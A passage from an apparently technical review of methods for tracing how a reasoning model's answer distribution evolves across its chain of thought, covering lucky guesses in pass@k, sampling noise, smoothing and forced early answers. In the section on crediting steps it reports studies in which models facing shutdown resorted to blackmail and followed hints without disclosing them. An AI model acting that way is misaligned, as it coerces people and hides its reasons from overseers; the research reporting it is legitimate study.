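
In a late spike, the model is almost finished and would fail in more than 95% of continuations, but it still gets the right answer. The Apple researchers attribute nearly all of these cases to guessing, based on traces they read closely. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B follows an unproductive approach almost to the end, then gives the correct answer, 80, while writing that its reasoning does not support it.

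Lucky guesses matter most for pass@k, which needs only one correct response among k. On the 2025 AIME, the researchers stopped counting responses with late spikes as successes. They report that the ordinary pass@k scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B were heavily inflated. To see how a few guesses can do this, suppose three of 128 responses to a question are correct, which gives a pass@64 of 88%. If two of the three have late spikes and are no longer counted, pass@64 falls to 50%, while pass@1 falls only from 2.3% to 0.8%.

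*Beyond Pass@k* explains this sensitivity with a measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its responses. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

For k = 64, half the weight is on success rates below 1.1%. In one set of probability problems, the answers took only 30 different values, so an untrained guesser would eventually solve every problem. The model tested reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts.

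A late spike can come from correct reasoning as well as from a guess, so the correction does not always hold. Suppose the last step of a problem is a calculation that a model gets right 4% of the time. In one trace it does the calculation properly and reaches the right answer. The curve stays at .04 until the last step and then jumps to 1, as it would for a guess with one chance in 25. The Apple study itself includes a trace in which the hard part comes late. The problem is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. A small Qwen2.5 model's chance of success hardly rose while it set up the equations and solved for the walking speed. Most of the rise came when it substituted the speed to find the length of the stop and added up the time.

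Large chunks make the problem worse for reasoning models. The last twentieth of a 10,000-token trace is 500 tokens, which is enough to drop a failed approach and carry out a short, valid one. Measuring more often near the end would locate the rise more precisely, but someone would still have to read the text there to tell a derivation from a guess.

Late spikes are also bound to be common on hard questions. Of every 100 traces with a value of .04 near the end, four will finish correctly on average, and each of those is a late spike. By Hart and Rinott's ratio, at most .05/v₀ of a model's correct traces on a question can have a value below .05 at any given point, where v₀ is the model's success rate on that question. The limit is 10% if the success rate is 50%, and there is no limit if the success rate is 5% or less. So the drop from 20% late spikes for Qwen2.5-1.5B to none for Qwen3-32B may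 reflect higher accuracy rather than a weaker tendency to guess.

The rule also misses some guesses. If a model guesses halfway through a trace and then sticks to its answer, the rule still counts the jump as an insight. If the model has memorised the answer, the curve is high from the start. The Apple researchers ran into a related problem when they built traces by repeatedly sampling several candidate chunks and keeping the one with the highest value. The resulting curves rose almost without interruption, but they point out that with unlimited candidates, the procedure could select a lucky guess.

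Other corrections to pass@k have different weaknesses. Raising τ in Cover@τ removes guesses by requiring reliability, but it also removes rare successes that the model properly worked out. CoT-Pass@k, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts a response only if its answer is correct and another model judges its reasoning to be correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested three such judges on 720 correct solutions. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of copies with one number changed in the middle. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning while keeping the answer also made little difference.

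These results give little reason to rely on the judges to catch a bare guess. They might still do so, since a single altered number may be only a typo and the last quarter of a trace may only repeat earlier checks. The curve has the advantage that persuasive writing cannot raise it unless the writing also leads continuations to the correct answer. A reasonable compromise would be to use late spikes to choose which traces to inspect, and to report pass@k with and without the traces that turn out to be guesses.

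### Partial traces from a stronger model

The same measurement can test whether one model benefits from another's work. The evaluator gives a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's trace and has it complete the rest. The martingale property does not constrain the result, because the weaker model did not write the prefix. A rise in the weaker model's average chance of success is therefore evidence that the prefix helped, unlike a rise measured only among correct traces.

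The Apple researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces from Qwen3-32B and from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. With both, its accuracy on AIME problems rose quickly as it received more of the trace, and 20% was enough for it to solve some problems it had not solved before. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B also improved with partial solutions from Qwen3-235B. Those solutions were the clean summaries that Qwen3-235B writes after reasoning, so 20% of one may contain far more of the solution than 20% of a raw trace.

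Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, obtained much weaker results on harder cases. They gave ten models 20% to 80% of the reasoning traces from three stronger models, on problems that the weaker model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On mathematics problems too hard for all ten, success rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. On problems chosen separately for each model, they ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. Traces from the model that had supplied a weaker model's training data were no more effective than other traces.

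The two studies are compatible if partial traces help mostly with problems that are only slightly too hard for the weaker model. But Li and Goyal also found that where success rates looked high, most of the guiding text already contained the answer. A model can copy an answer without following any of the reasoning, so a test of transfer should report results separately for prefixes that do not yet contain the answer.

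## Estimating the path by sampling continuations

The continuation distribution covers every way the trace could go on, so evaluators cannot read it directly from the model. They estimate it by having the model finish the trace many times from the same prefix and counting the answers. This takes a lot of computation, and with the sample sizes that are usually practical, random error produces switches and movement that are easy to mistake for changes in the reasoning.

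### The procedure

The method that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Sample one trace from the model at a fixed temperature and token limit. Store its text and final answer.
2. Choose the checkpoints, including the bare question and the end of the trace.
3. At each checkpoint, give the model the prefix and draw N independent continuations with the same settings, each running to a final answer.
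4. Parse every answer into its standard form, and put outputs with no readable answer in a category of their own.
5. Divide the count for each answer by N.

In symbols, with a hat to mark an estimate,

p̂ₖ(a) = (number of continuations from checkpoint k that end in a) / N

At checkpoint 3 of trace A, the true probabilities of the answers 12, 18 and 20 are .55, .40 and .05. If 16 continuations split 8, 7 and 1, the estimates are .50, .44 and .06. Another 16 might split 7, 8 and 1, which would make the correct answer, 18, the most frequent. In nearly a third of such samples of 16, 12 would appear no more often than 18.

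In step 3, it is safest to cut the stored tokens rather than the printed text. If the text is cut in the middle of a word, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens than the original ones, and the continuations would then start from a slightly different state.

### Cost

A trace of K tokens with a checkpoint every s tokens needs N(⌈K/s⌉ + 1) continuations, where the brackets mean rounding up. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original trace, the average length is K/2, so the model generates roughly

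N × (K/s) × (K/2) = NK²/2s

tokens. Doubling the length of the trace quadruples the cost, unless the evaluator also spaces the checkpoints further apart. With N = 16:

| Trace length | Checkpoints | Continuations | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | Every 16 tokens | 624 | 185,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | Every 16 tokens | 20,016 | 200 million |
| 20,000 tokens | 20 equal steps | 336 | 3.4 million |

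The 600-token row matches the longest traces in the sixteen-model study. With the computation in the middle row, a model could write 10,000 new traces of 20,000 tokens each. The model must also read each prefix, although most software can process a prefix once and reuse the result for all its continuations.

Bigelow and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses at every token, which took about a million tokens, or $2, per response, so they used only 30 questions per task. At the same price, the 20,000-token trace in the middle row would cost $400. Larger experiments are possible with small open-weight models. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, drew 272,000 continuations of up to 32,000 tokens each, but only eight per condition at each point they examined. Forcing an immediate answer at each checkpoint is far cheaper, but it measures the distribution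 of immediate answers instead.

### False movement and false switches

Suppose a model is undecided between two answers throughout a trace, with a probability of .5 for each. The true path length is zero. Two successive estimates from 16 continuations will nevertheless differ by .14 on average, so over 20 steps the measured path length will be about 2.8. In general, for two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average false distance per step is approximately

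2 √( p(1 − p) / πN )

The next table gives the results for N = 16, which are calculated from the binomial distribution, not measured in a study. The true number of switches is zero in every row. In the first row, the two answers stay tied, so the set of dominant answers never changes.

| True probability of the leading answer | False movement per step | False path length, 20 steps | False switches, 20 steps |
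|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .14 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| .60 | .14 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| .80 | .11 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| .95 | .06 | 1.1 | 0 |
| .99 | .02 | 0.3 | 0 |

False switches are common only when the leading answers are close, but even a lead of 60 to 40 is close enough. With 16 continuations and two equally likely answers, the standard error of the difference between their estimated probabilities is .25, so the continuations would have to split 12 to 4 before the lead reached two standard errors.

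False movement declines as the leading answer becomes more probable, which may partly explain why accurate models look steadier. If one model's leading answer stayed at probability .95 throughout every trace and another's stayed at .50, the first model's measured path length per step would be .08 lower, even though neither moved. That difference is about half the standard deviation between models in the sixteen-model study (.164). Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the martingale property implies that accurate models also have less room for real movement. Anyone with the original answer counts could calculate how much of the difference in steadiness comes from noise.

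### Effects on the other metrics

Estimated entropy is too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers and so makes the distribution look too concentrated. For m possible answers and N continuations, the shortfall is approximately (m − 1)/(2N). With 16 continuations, this is about .03 nats for two answers and .13 for five equally likely ones. Because the bias grows with the number of possible answers, a trace that narrows from five answers to one will appear to lose less entropy than it did. With 20 equally likely answers, 16 continuations would contain only about 11 different ones on average.

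A model may still be able to produce an answer that appears in none of the sampled continuations. Lee and colleagues classed a point in a trace as lacking necessary knowledge if none of its continuations was correct, but cautioned that a finite sample cannot establish that the knowledge is missing. An answer with a probability of .10 would be absent from eight continuations 43% of the time, and from 16 continuations 19% of the time.

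Temporal concentration and directness are sensitive to noise because both depend on the distance travelled. For example, a 20-step trace might stay at 50–50 for the first ten steps, jump to certainty in the eleventh and stay there. Its true concentration is .05, the lowest possible value, and its true directness is 1. With 16 continuations per checkpoint, the measured concentration would be about .3 and the measured directness about .26, so the single jump would look like a long, wandering path.

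The estimated settling time can be too late, because a single low reading can delay it. Suppose an answer has a probability of .85 from start to finish, so its true settling time at a threshold of .8 is zero. With 16 continuations per checkpoint, at least 13 must give that answer to meet the threshold, and each checkpoint has a 21% chance of falling short. About one such trace in five would therefore fall short at the last checkpoint and appear never to settle. With 21 checkpoints, about half of the other traces would appear to settle only at one of the last three.

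The estimated probability of a given answer at a given checkpoint is noisy but unbiased. The errors cancel in an average over many traces, so an average curve can be accurate even with one continuation per checkpoint. For questions about averages, it usually makes sense to measure many traces with few continuations each. Noise does bias metrics that use absolute differences, logarithms, thresholds or the identity of the leading answer, and averaging these metrics over more traces doesn't remove the bias.

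### Reducing and measuring the noise

Drawing more continuations per checkpoint reduces false movement slowly. In the 50–50 case, an evaluator would need about 800 per checkpoint to bring it down from .14 to .02 per step. Using fewer checkpoints can be more effective. With 336 continuations in total, an evaluator could use 21 checkpoints with 16 each, for a false path length of 2.8, or six checkpoints with 56 each, for a length of 0.4. The six-checkpoint design would miss any reversal that began and ended between two checkpoints.

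An evaluator can also calculate how much movement noise alone would produce. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they pool the 32 answers, split them at random into two groups of 16 and measure the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times gives the distances to expect if the distribution had not changed. A path length means little unless it clearly exceeds the total from these random splits.

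For squared changes, an evaluator can remove the bias by splitting each checkpoint's continuations into two halves. If p̂ and p̂′ are the estimates from the two halves, then

E[ (p̂ₖ₊₁ − p̂ₖ)(p̂′ₖ₊₁ − p̂′ₖ) ] = (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ)²

because the errors in the two halves are independent. Total variation distance has no equally simple correction, so the random divisions are the more practical check there.

In the undecided trace with 20 steps, the largest false step would typically be between .3 and .45. An evaluator who searches for the largest change should therefore draw new continuations on both sides of it and use only those to estimate its size.

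### Curves with hundreds of samples per point

If much of the jaggedness in published paths is noise, sampling more continuations should make the curves smoother. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, August 2026) tested this. Silico, an AI agent, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It drew 200 continuations for each plausible next token, at every token of the Llama responses and at every sentence of the longer reasoning traces, for a total of 1.77 billion tokens.

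The error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as expected if the only noise comes from drawing a limited number of independent answers. On two questions with 1,000 continuations per option, the curves were smooth except at a few forks, where the distribution changed suddenly, sometimes after a single token. This suggests that many of the small ups and downs in a path based on 16 or 30 continuations are sampling noise.

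If the true curve is mostly smooth, neighbouring checkpoints contain information about one another. Bigelow and colleagues use this in a smoothing method. It first uses a change-point algorithm to divide the path wherever the answer counts shift abruptly. It then averages the counts at nearby checkpoints within each segment, giving more weight to closer ones. It chooses its settings by testing how well each version predicts held-out answers.

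When continuations were sampled at every token, 30 with smoothing were as accurate as about 220 without it. With a checkpoint every four tokens, 30 with smoothing were as accurate as about 100 without it, but smoothing no longer helped when there were 100 continuations. For the distilled reasoning model, 30 continuations per sentence with smoothing were as accurate as three times as many without it.

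Most of the benefit of smoothing comes from the flat parts of the curve, which are the least interesting. Smoothing improved accuracy near forks of moderate size but not near larger ones, and at the largest it was slightly worse than the raw data. Averaging without first finding the change points kept at least 93% of the overall improvement but blurred the forks, so a good average score can hide a failure at the points that matter most. On one question, the blurring raised the error from .009 to .272.

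Wide spacing also makes the estimates less accurate near forks. With 30 continuations, the error within ten tokens of a fork rose from .07 at a spacing of four tokens to .09 at eight and .16 at 16, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that at that spacing the method has effectively missed the fork. If the change lasts, a widely spaced path will still show a difference between the checkpoints before and after the fork, but not where between them the change happened. The sixteen-model study used a spacing of 16 tokens, so it can show that an answer took the lead but often not which words were responsible.

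The method's uncertainty intervals are unreliable. On the two questions used for development, its 90% intervals contained the observed value only 48% to 64% of the time. The researchers recommend using the smoothed curve without the intervals. Their continuations were also short, limited to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model, so whether much longer traces have equally smooth curves has yet to be tested.

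Change-point methods can also miss a real change if they simplify the path too much. In their 2024 study, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each distribution to its distance from the starting distribution before looking for changes. They found at least one change point in 27% of GPT-3.5's responses on GSM8K and 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. But suppose three answers start out equally likely, and the probabilities later jump from (.6, .2, .2) to (.2, .6, .2). Both distributions are equally far from the start, so the method would detect no change, even though the leading answer is different. *Forking Fast* avoids this by using the full answer counts.

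### Crediting a change to a step

Once a jump is clearly larger than the noise, it is tempting to conclude that the sentence just before it was important. The size of the jump depends on how much the sentence matters, but also on how predictable it was. Let r be the probability that the model writes this sentence or an equivalent one at that point. Let v₁ be the chance of finishing correctly with the sentence and v₀ the chance without it. The value before the sentence is r v₁ + (1 − r) v₀, so the jump is

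v₁ − [r v₁ + (1 − r) v₀] = (1 − r)(v₁ − v₀)

Suppose a key idea raises the chance of success from .10 to .80. When the idea appears, the curve rises by only .07 if the model produces it 90% of the time, but by .63 if the model produces it 10% of the time. In the earlier multiplication example, the model always writes the steps it needs, so r = 1 and the curve stays flat.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) separate the two factors. They cut a trace before a sentence and draw 100 continuations, then cut it after the sentence and draw 100 more. From the first set, they keep only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, as judged by a sentence-embedding model. The sentence's "counterfactual importance" is the KL divergence between the answer distributions of the two sets. If the reasoning model nearly always repeats the original idea, few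 usable continuations remain and the estimate is noisy. The divergence is infinite if an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, so the counts need a small adjustment.

The researchers applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than those that carried out calculations. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut that leads to 20, and its chance of success declined over several sentences. It then wrote that it would convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply at that sentence, well before it did the conversion.

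Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can write it again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) addresses this by resampling until the content stays away, and calls the number of attempts the sentence's "resilience". It then measures the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. The main test was a fictional scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Across four reasoning models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

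The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens later. A continuation that ends in blackmail will probably contain another sentence about the plan, so continuations without one will mostly end some other way, whether or not removing the original sentence made the difference. Part of the measured importance of planning may come from this selection. The objection applies less to self-preservation, whose measured effect was close to zero even after the selection. Macar and colleagues still do not treat this result as proof that self-preservation plays no role, because a motive could influence a model without appearing in the text.

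Lee and colleagues measure the effect of expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" by comparing two sets of continuations. One set starts just after the expression. The other starts just before it, and in that set the model may not use any of nine such expressions. The ban keeps these expressions from returning without selecting continuations by later events, but the model can still express doubt in other words, and its writing may become less natural.

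The continuation depends only on the question and the text so far, so adding a sentence does cause the measured change, compared with what the model would otherwise have written. But even a large, correctly measured effect could come from the sentence's wording or format rather than its content. On a GSM8K question about electricity use, Bigelow and colleagues found a fork at an opening parenthesis. After the parenthesis, GPT-3.5's most probable answer was $3,528, while the alternative token led to $504. Both were wrong, and the parenthesis introduced a remark that the solution did not need. A useful test is to replace a sentence with paraphrases that the model would plausibly write. If the effect persists across several paraphrases, the meaning is a more likely explanation than the exact words.

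The influence may also be spread across the trace, with no sudden jump. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved progressively longer prefixes of each trace to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each prefix. The wrong answer usually became more probable gradually, as many sentences each carried a small part of the hint's effect. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint discouraged the model from reconsidering.

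Estimating the effect of a kind of sentence, rather than of one particular sentence, can take less compute. In an experiment on job applications, the same researchers had Qwen3-8B assess each version of a résumé 500 times and drew only one continuation from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the probability of an interview within each group. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified tended to lower that probability. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a rejection but had hardly any effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

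### Probing several models' traces with one model

An evaluator can also use one fixed model to continue traces written by several others. This puts all the traces on a common scale and works even if the evaluator can't run the original models. As with the partial traces in the previous section, the path then describes the model that continues the trace and need not be a martingale. If the fixed model can solve the question alone, every trace will look helpful from the start. If the question is far too hard for it, the curve may stay near zero until the answer appears in the text.

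Macar and colleagues provide some evidence that a model responds differently to text it would not have written. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences meant to discourage the behaviour. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect, while sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. However, sentences from the same model's other traces also worked poorly, so the problem seems to be more that the inserted sentences fit poorly with the surrounding text than that another author wrote them. A complete prefix from another model is at least internally consistent, so the result may apply to it less strongly.

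Before relying on a fixed model, an evaluator could test it on open-weight models by comparing the paths estimated from its continuations with those estimated from the models' own. If the paths agree on which answer leads and where the leading answer changes, the fixed model is a reasonable substitute for that kind of question.

### Access to closed models

To estimate a full path, an evaluator needs the raw trace, the ability to make the model continue from a chosen point in it, and control over the sampling settings, or at least assurance that they stay the same. Only methods that weight alternative next tokens also need token probabilities. Open-weight models meet all these requirements. As of November 2026, the developers of the leading closed models do not offer outside users the raw trace.

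OpenAI's API does not show reasoning tokens. Developers can pass reasoning from one request to the next, but only as opaque or encrypted items. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini API returns only the final output by default, but developers can request summaries of the reasoning.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes the optional summaries. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that supply the start of the reply, and recent models reject non-default temperatures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

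Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning partly to prevent distillation, or training another model on that reasoning. For the newest models, its API checks that users send encrypted reasoning back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that without this check, users could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The check also prevents experiments that keep the reasoning but change the context.

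A summary is a poor replacement for the trace. It leaves out text that may have affected the answer, and its sentences may not correspond to particular points in the trace. Giving part of a summary to an open-weight model would measure how useful the summary is to that model, but would provide little evidence of how Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra reached its answer.

Two partial measurements remain possible. Anyone can run a closed model repeatedly on the bare question, which estimates the distribution at checkpoint 0. For tasks in which the model reasons between tool calls (such as requests to run a search or a program), the API rules should also allow a coarse path, with each tool call as a checkpoint. At each one, the evaluator would return the encrypted reasoning unchanged with the tool's result, send the same conversation many times and count the final answers. The counts could show between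 which two calls an answer took the lead, but the reasoning between those calls would stay hidden.

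## Estimating the path by forcing an early answer

Forcing an answer at each checkpoint takes much less compute than sampling continuations, because the model doesn't have to finish its reasoning. The resulting path shows what the model would answer if stopped, which can differ from what it would answer after finishing. The path also depends on how the evaluator ends the reasoning and reads the reply, and a poor choice of either method can cause answer switches and accuracy drops unrelated to the reasoning.

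### The procedure

The evaluator generates one trace, stores it, and does the following at each checkpoint:

1. Cut the trace.
2. Add the marker that closes the model's reasoning block.
3. Add an answer cue, such as "The answer is" or the opening of an answer box.
4. Read the model's probabilities for the next token, or have the model write a short answer.

Multiple-choice questions suit this method because the whole answer can be a single token, the option letter. The software computes each letter's probability directly, which avoids sampling noise and the false movement it creates in the path.

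When an answer takes more than one token, the evaluator can sample several short answers and count how often each appears, but this brings back sampling noise. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) samples eight answers at each randomly chosen stopping point.

For a 20,000-token trace with 21 checkpoints, reading an option letter at each checkpoint takes 21 generated tokens, while generating 16 continuations at each takes 3.4 million. This saving depends on the software reusing its computation for the prefix, which is possible only if the cue comes after the trace. One method for stopping models early put the request for a confidence score in a new prompt. The model would have had to process the whole trace again, so Nguyen and colleagues moved the request to the end of the trace.

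Directly computed probabilities do not reflect the temperature at which the model normally answers. If two options have probabilities of .70 and .30, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 returns the first about 80% of the time. An evaluator comparing forced answers with finished ones should apply the same temperature to both.

### Early answering in 2023

Lanham and colleagues introduced early answering. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The traces were short, averaging four sentences. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked the model for the single most likely answer and read its probability for each option.

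They summarised the results as an area over the curve. Let m(x) be the share of traces whose forced answer after a fraction x of the text matches the answer after the whole text. Then

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

They calculated this area separately for each trace length and took a weighted average. An area of 0 means the text never changed the answer. Suppose the probabilities in the running example came from forced answers. The leading answer in trace A matches the final one at checkpoints 2, 4 and 5, so joining the checkpoints with straight lines gives an area of .5. For trace B, the area is .2.

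The area was .44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and .02 on the easier of two sets of school science questions. The area had little relation to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On the logic benchmark LogiQA, the area was .26, the second highest, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, a text-completion benchmark, the area was .12 and reasoning lowered accuracy by nearly five points. The measure counts every change of answer equally, including changes from right to wrong and from one wrong answer to another.

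### Accuracy and confidence in five open-weight models

Ballon and colleagues applied the method to much longer traces from three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions on 14 subjects with up to ten options. Each model answered every question three times. The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced an answer and recorded the probability of each option letter. To force an answer from the Qwen3 models, they added a sentence about the user's limited time, followed by the closing marker. For the gpt-oss models, they closed the reasoning channel and opened the final-answer channel.

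Forced answers became more accurate as the models received more of their traces:

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no reasoning | GPQA Diamond, whole trace | MMLU-Pro, no reasoning | MMLU-Pro, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | 54.4% | 40.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 49.0% | 43.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4% | 62.5% | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6% | 65.7% | 42.5% | 74.6% |
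| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3% | 73.1% | 46.4% | 79.4% |

The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. Some of this late rise may come from the model matching its answer to an option letter rather than working out the answer. In one printed example, gpt-oss-20b has to find the densest of four planets, which are labelled a to d in the question but listed in a different order in answer options A to D. The model favours planet c early in the trace, but works out only near the end that planet c is option D. If forced to answer in between, it could easily say C, and the path would then show a late switch from a wrong answer to the right one.

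Confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. Before the end of the trace, the models gave their leading option a higher probability when it was correct than when it was wrong. The gap was 5 to 15 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 on MMLU-Pro. By the end, it had almost disappeared for every model except Qwen3-8B. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b gave its final answers an average probability that rounds to 100%, but only 73.1% of them were correct.

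A probability near 1 is normal at that point, because the trace has usually stated an answer. It means the text already determines the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Anyone using forced-answer confidence to predict errors should therefore also check readings from earlier in the trace.

### Controls for length, form and wording

More accurate answers after a longer prefix do not prove that the reasoning helped. The extra text might have helped merely by being long, by looking like reasoning or by containing the right words. Ballon and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing each prefix with a control of the same length:

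- **Random:** tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A gain here would come from length alone.
- **Swapped:** the beginning of the model's trace for another question. A gain here would come from the general form of reasoning.
- **Shuffled:** the original tokens in random order. A gain here would come from the vocabulary of the trace without its structure.

The table shows the percentage-point change in MMLU-Pro accuracy, compared with no reasoning, for each text at the length of the whole trace.

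| Model | Original | Random | Swapped | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Length and form therefore explain almost none of the gain. Swapped traces lowered accuracy, perhaps because they contain reasoning for option letters that belong to a different question. On GPQA Diamond, the controls changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +9.3 points, while the original traces raised it by 18 to 31 points.

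Shuffled traces kept between a quarter and a third of the gain on MMLU-Pro. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that shuffled text kept more of it. They had one model write out its reasoning and then gave the text to a model that had to answer at once. In one set of 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the text and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%, shuffling blocks of three words lowered it to 78.3%, and shuffling individual words lowered it to 69.6%, which still kept more than half the gain. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

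The two studies used different models and shuffled different units. Ballon and colleagues shuffled tokens, which can be fragments of words, so their control destroyed more of the content. Still, given both results, a rising forced-answer path is good evidence that the text has gained material relevant to the question, but weaker evidence that the model follows the argument from step to step, since text with the steps in the wrong order can produce nearly the same answers.

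### Giving a stronger model a weaker model's trace

Ballon and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model can recover from a weaker model's mistakes. They took prefixes after which the weaker model's forced answer was wrong and gave them to the stronger model. It either had to answer at once or could reason further first. The rescue rate is the share of cases in which the stronger model answered correctly, and the anchoring rate is the share in which it repeated the weaker model's wrong answer. These are averages for some of the pairs on GPQA Diamond:

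| Trace from | Answer from | Rescue, at once | Rescue, after reasoning | Anchoring, at once | Anchoring, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 25.8% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-120b | 25.5% | 62.2% | 51.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-120b | 25.7% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 26.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | 19.3% | 55.4% | 55.9% | 27.6% |

Picking one of four options at random would rescue 25% of cases and repeat the wrong answer in another 25%. So when the stronger models had to answer immediately, they found the correct option no more often than chance and repeated the wrong one about twice as often as chance. On MMLU-Pro, immediate rescue rates were 15% to 27%, above the roughly 10% expected from random picking. Further reasoning helped for every pair on both benchmarks.

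Longer prefixes made recovery harder. On GPQA Diamond, the rescue rate after further reasoning was 43–68% across pairs when the prefix was a fifth of the trace, and 26–50% when it was four-fifths. Anchoring rose from 15–33% to 30–57%.

Some of this decline probably comes from selection. A question that the weaker model still gets wrong after 80% of its trace is likely to be harder for both models than one it gets wrong after 20%. Anchoring rates also include cases where both models would have chosen the same tempting option independently. To isolate the effect of the prefix, an evaluator would need the stronger model's answers to the same questions without the prefix.

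### Option letters and stray probability

Formatting can make late reasoning look harmful. Ballon and colleagues found that it caused a sharp fall in Qwen3-8B's accuracy between 90% and 100% of the trace. In about 27% of its traces, the model produced a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, its forced answer was option A in 68.3% of these traces and 11.4% of the others, and its accuracy was 33.6% and 71.6% respectively. As a result, Qwen3-8B scored below the smaller Qwen3-4B.

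The model likely put most of its probability on the token that opens the box, and the procedure then chose among the option letters using the small probabilities that remained. On average, Qwen3-8B put 25.5% of its probability on tokens other than option letters, close to the share of traces with a box. Suppose the token that opens the box has a probability of .90, and options A to D have .04, .03, .02 and .01. The procedure chooses A, although the model might write B with near certainty once the box is open. Dividing the four option probabilities by their sum makes the problem harder to see, because A's probability then becomes .40.

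Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by including the opening of the box in the cue. An evaluator can also let the model write a few tokens and parse the result. Either way, the published path should include the probability outside the listed options. For the Qwen3 models, that probability generally fell over the trace, so renormalised probabilities are least reliable at the early checkpoints. Some tokenizers have separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space, and an evaluator who counts only one may miss much of the answer's probability.

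Discarding unreadable answers introduces a selection effect. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) used forced answers to study whether models read "some" as "some but not all" while they reason. Many shortened Qwen3.5 traces gave no valid answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers dropped 1,163 traces that had an invalid answer at one or more checkpoints, and they caution that the model's curve describes only the remaining traces. They base their main claim on other models with nearly complete data. Dropping traces can distort a path if the model is more likely to give an unreadable answer when it is undecided.

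Forcing a model to choose from a list of options can also hide an answer that isn't on the list. Lanham and colleagues found that when a trace led to a value outside the list, their model often chose the nearest option. A forced-answer path would show this as support for that option.

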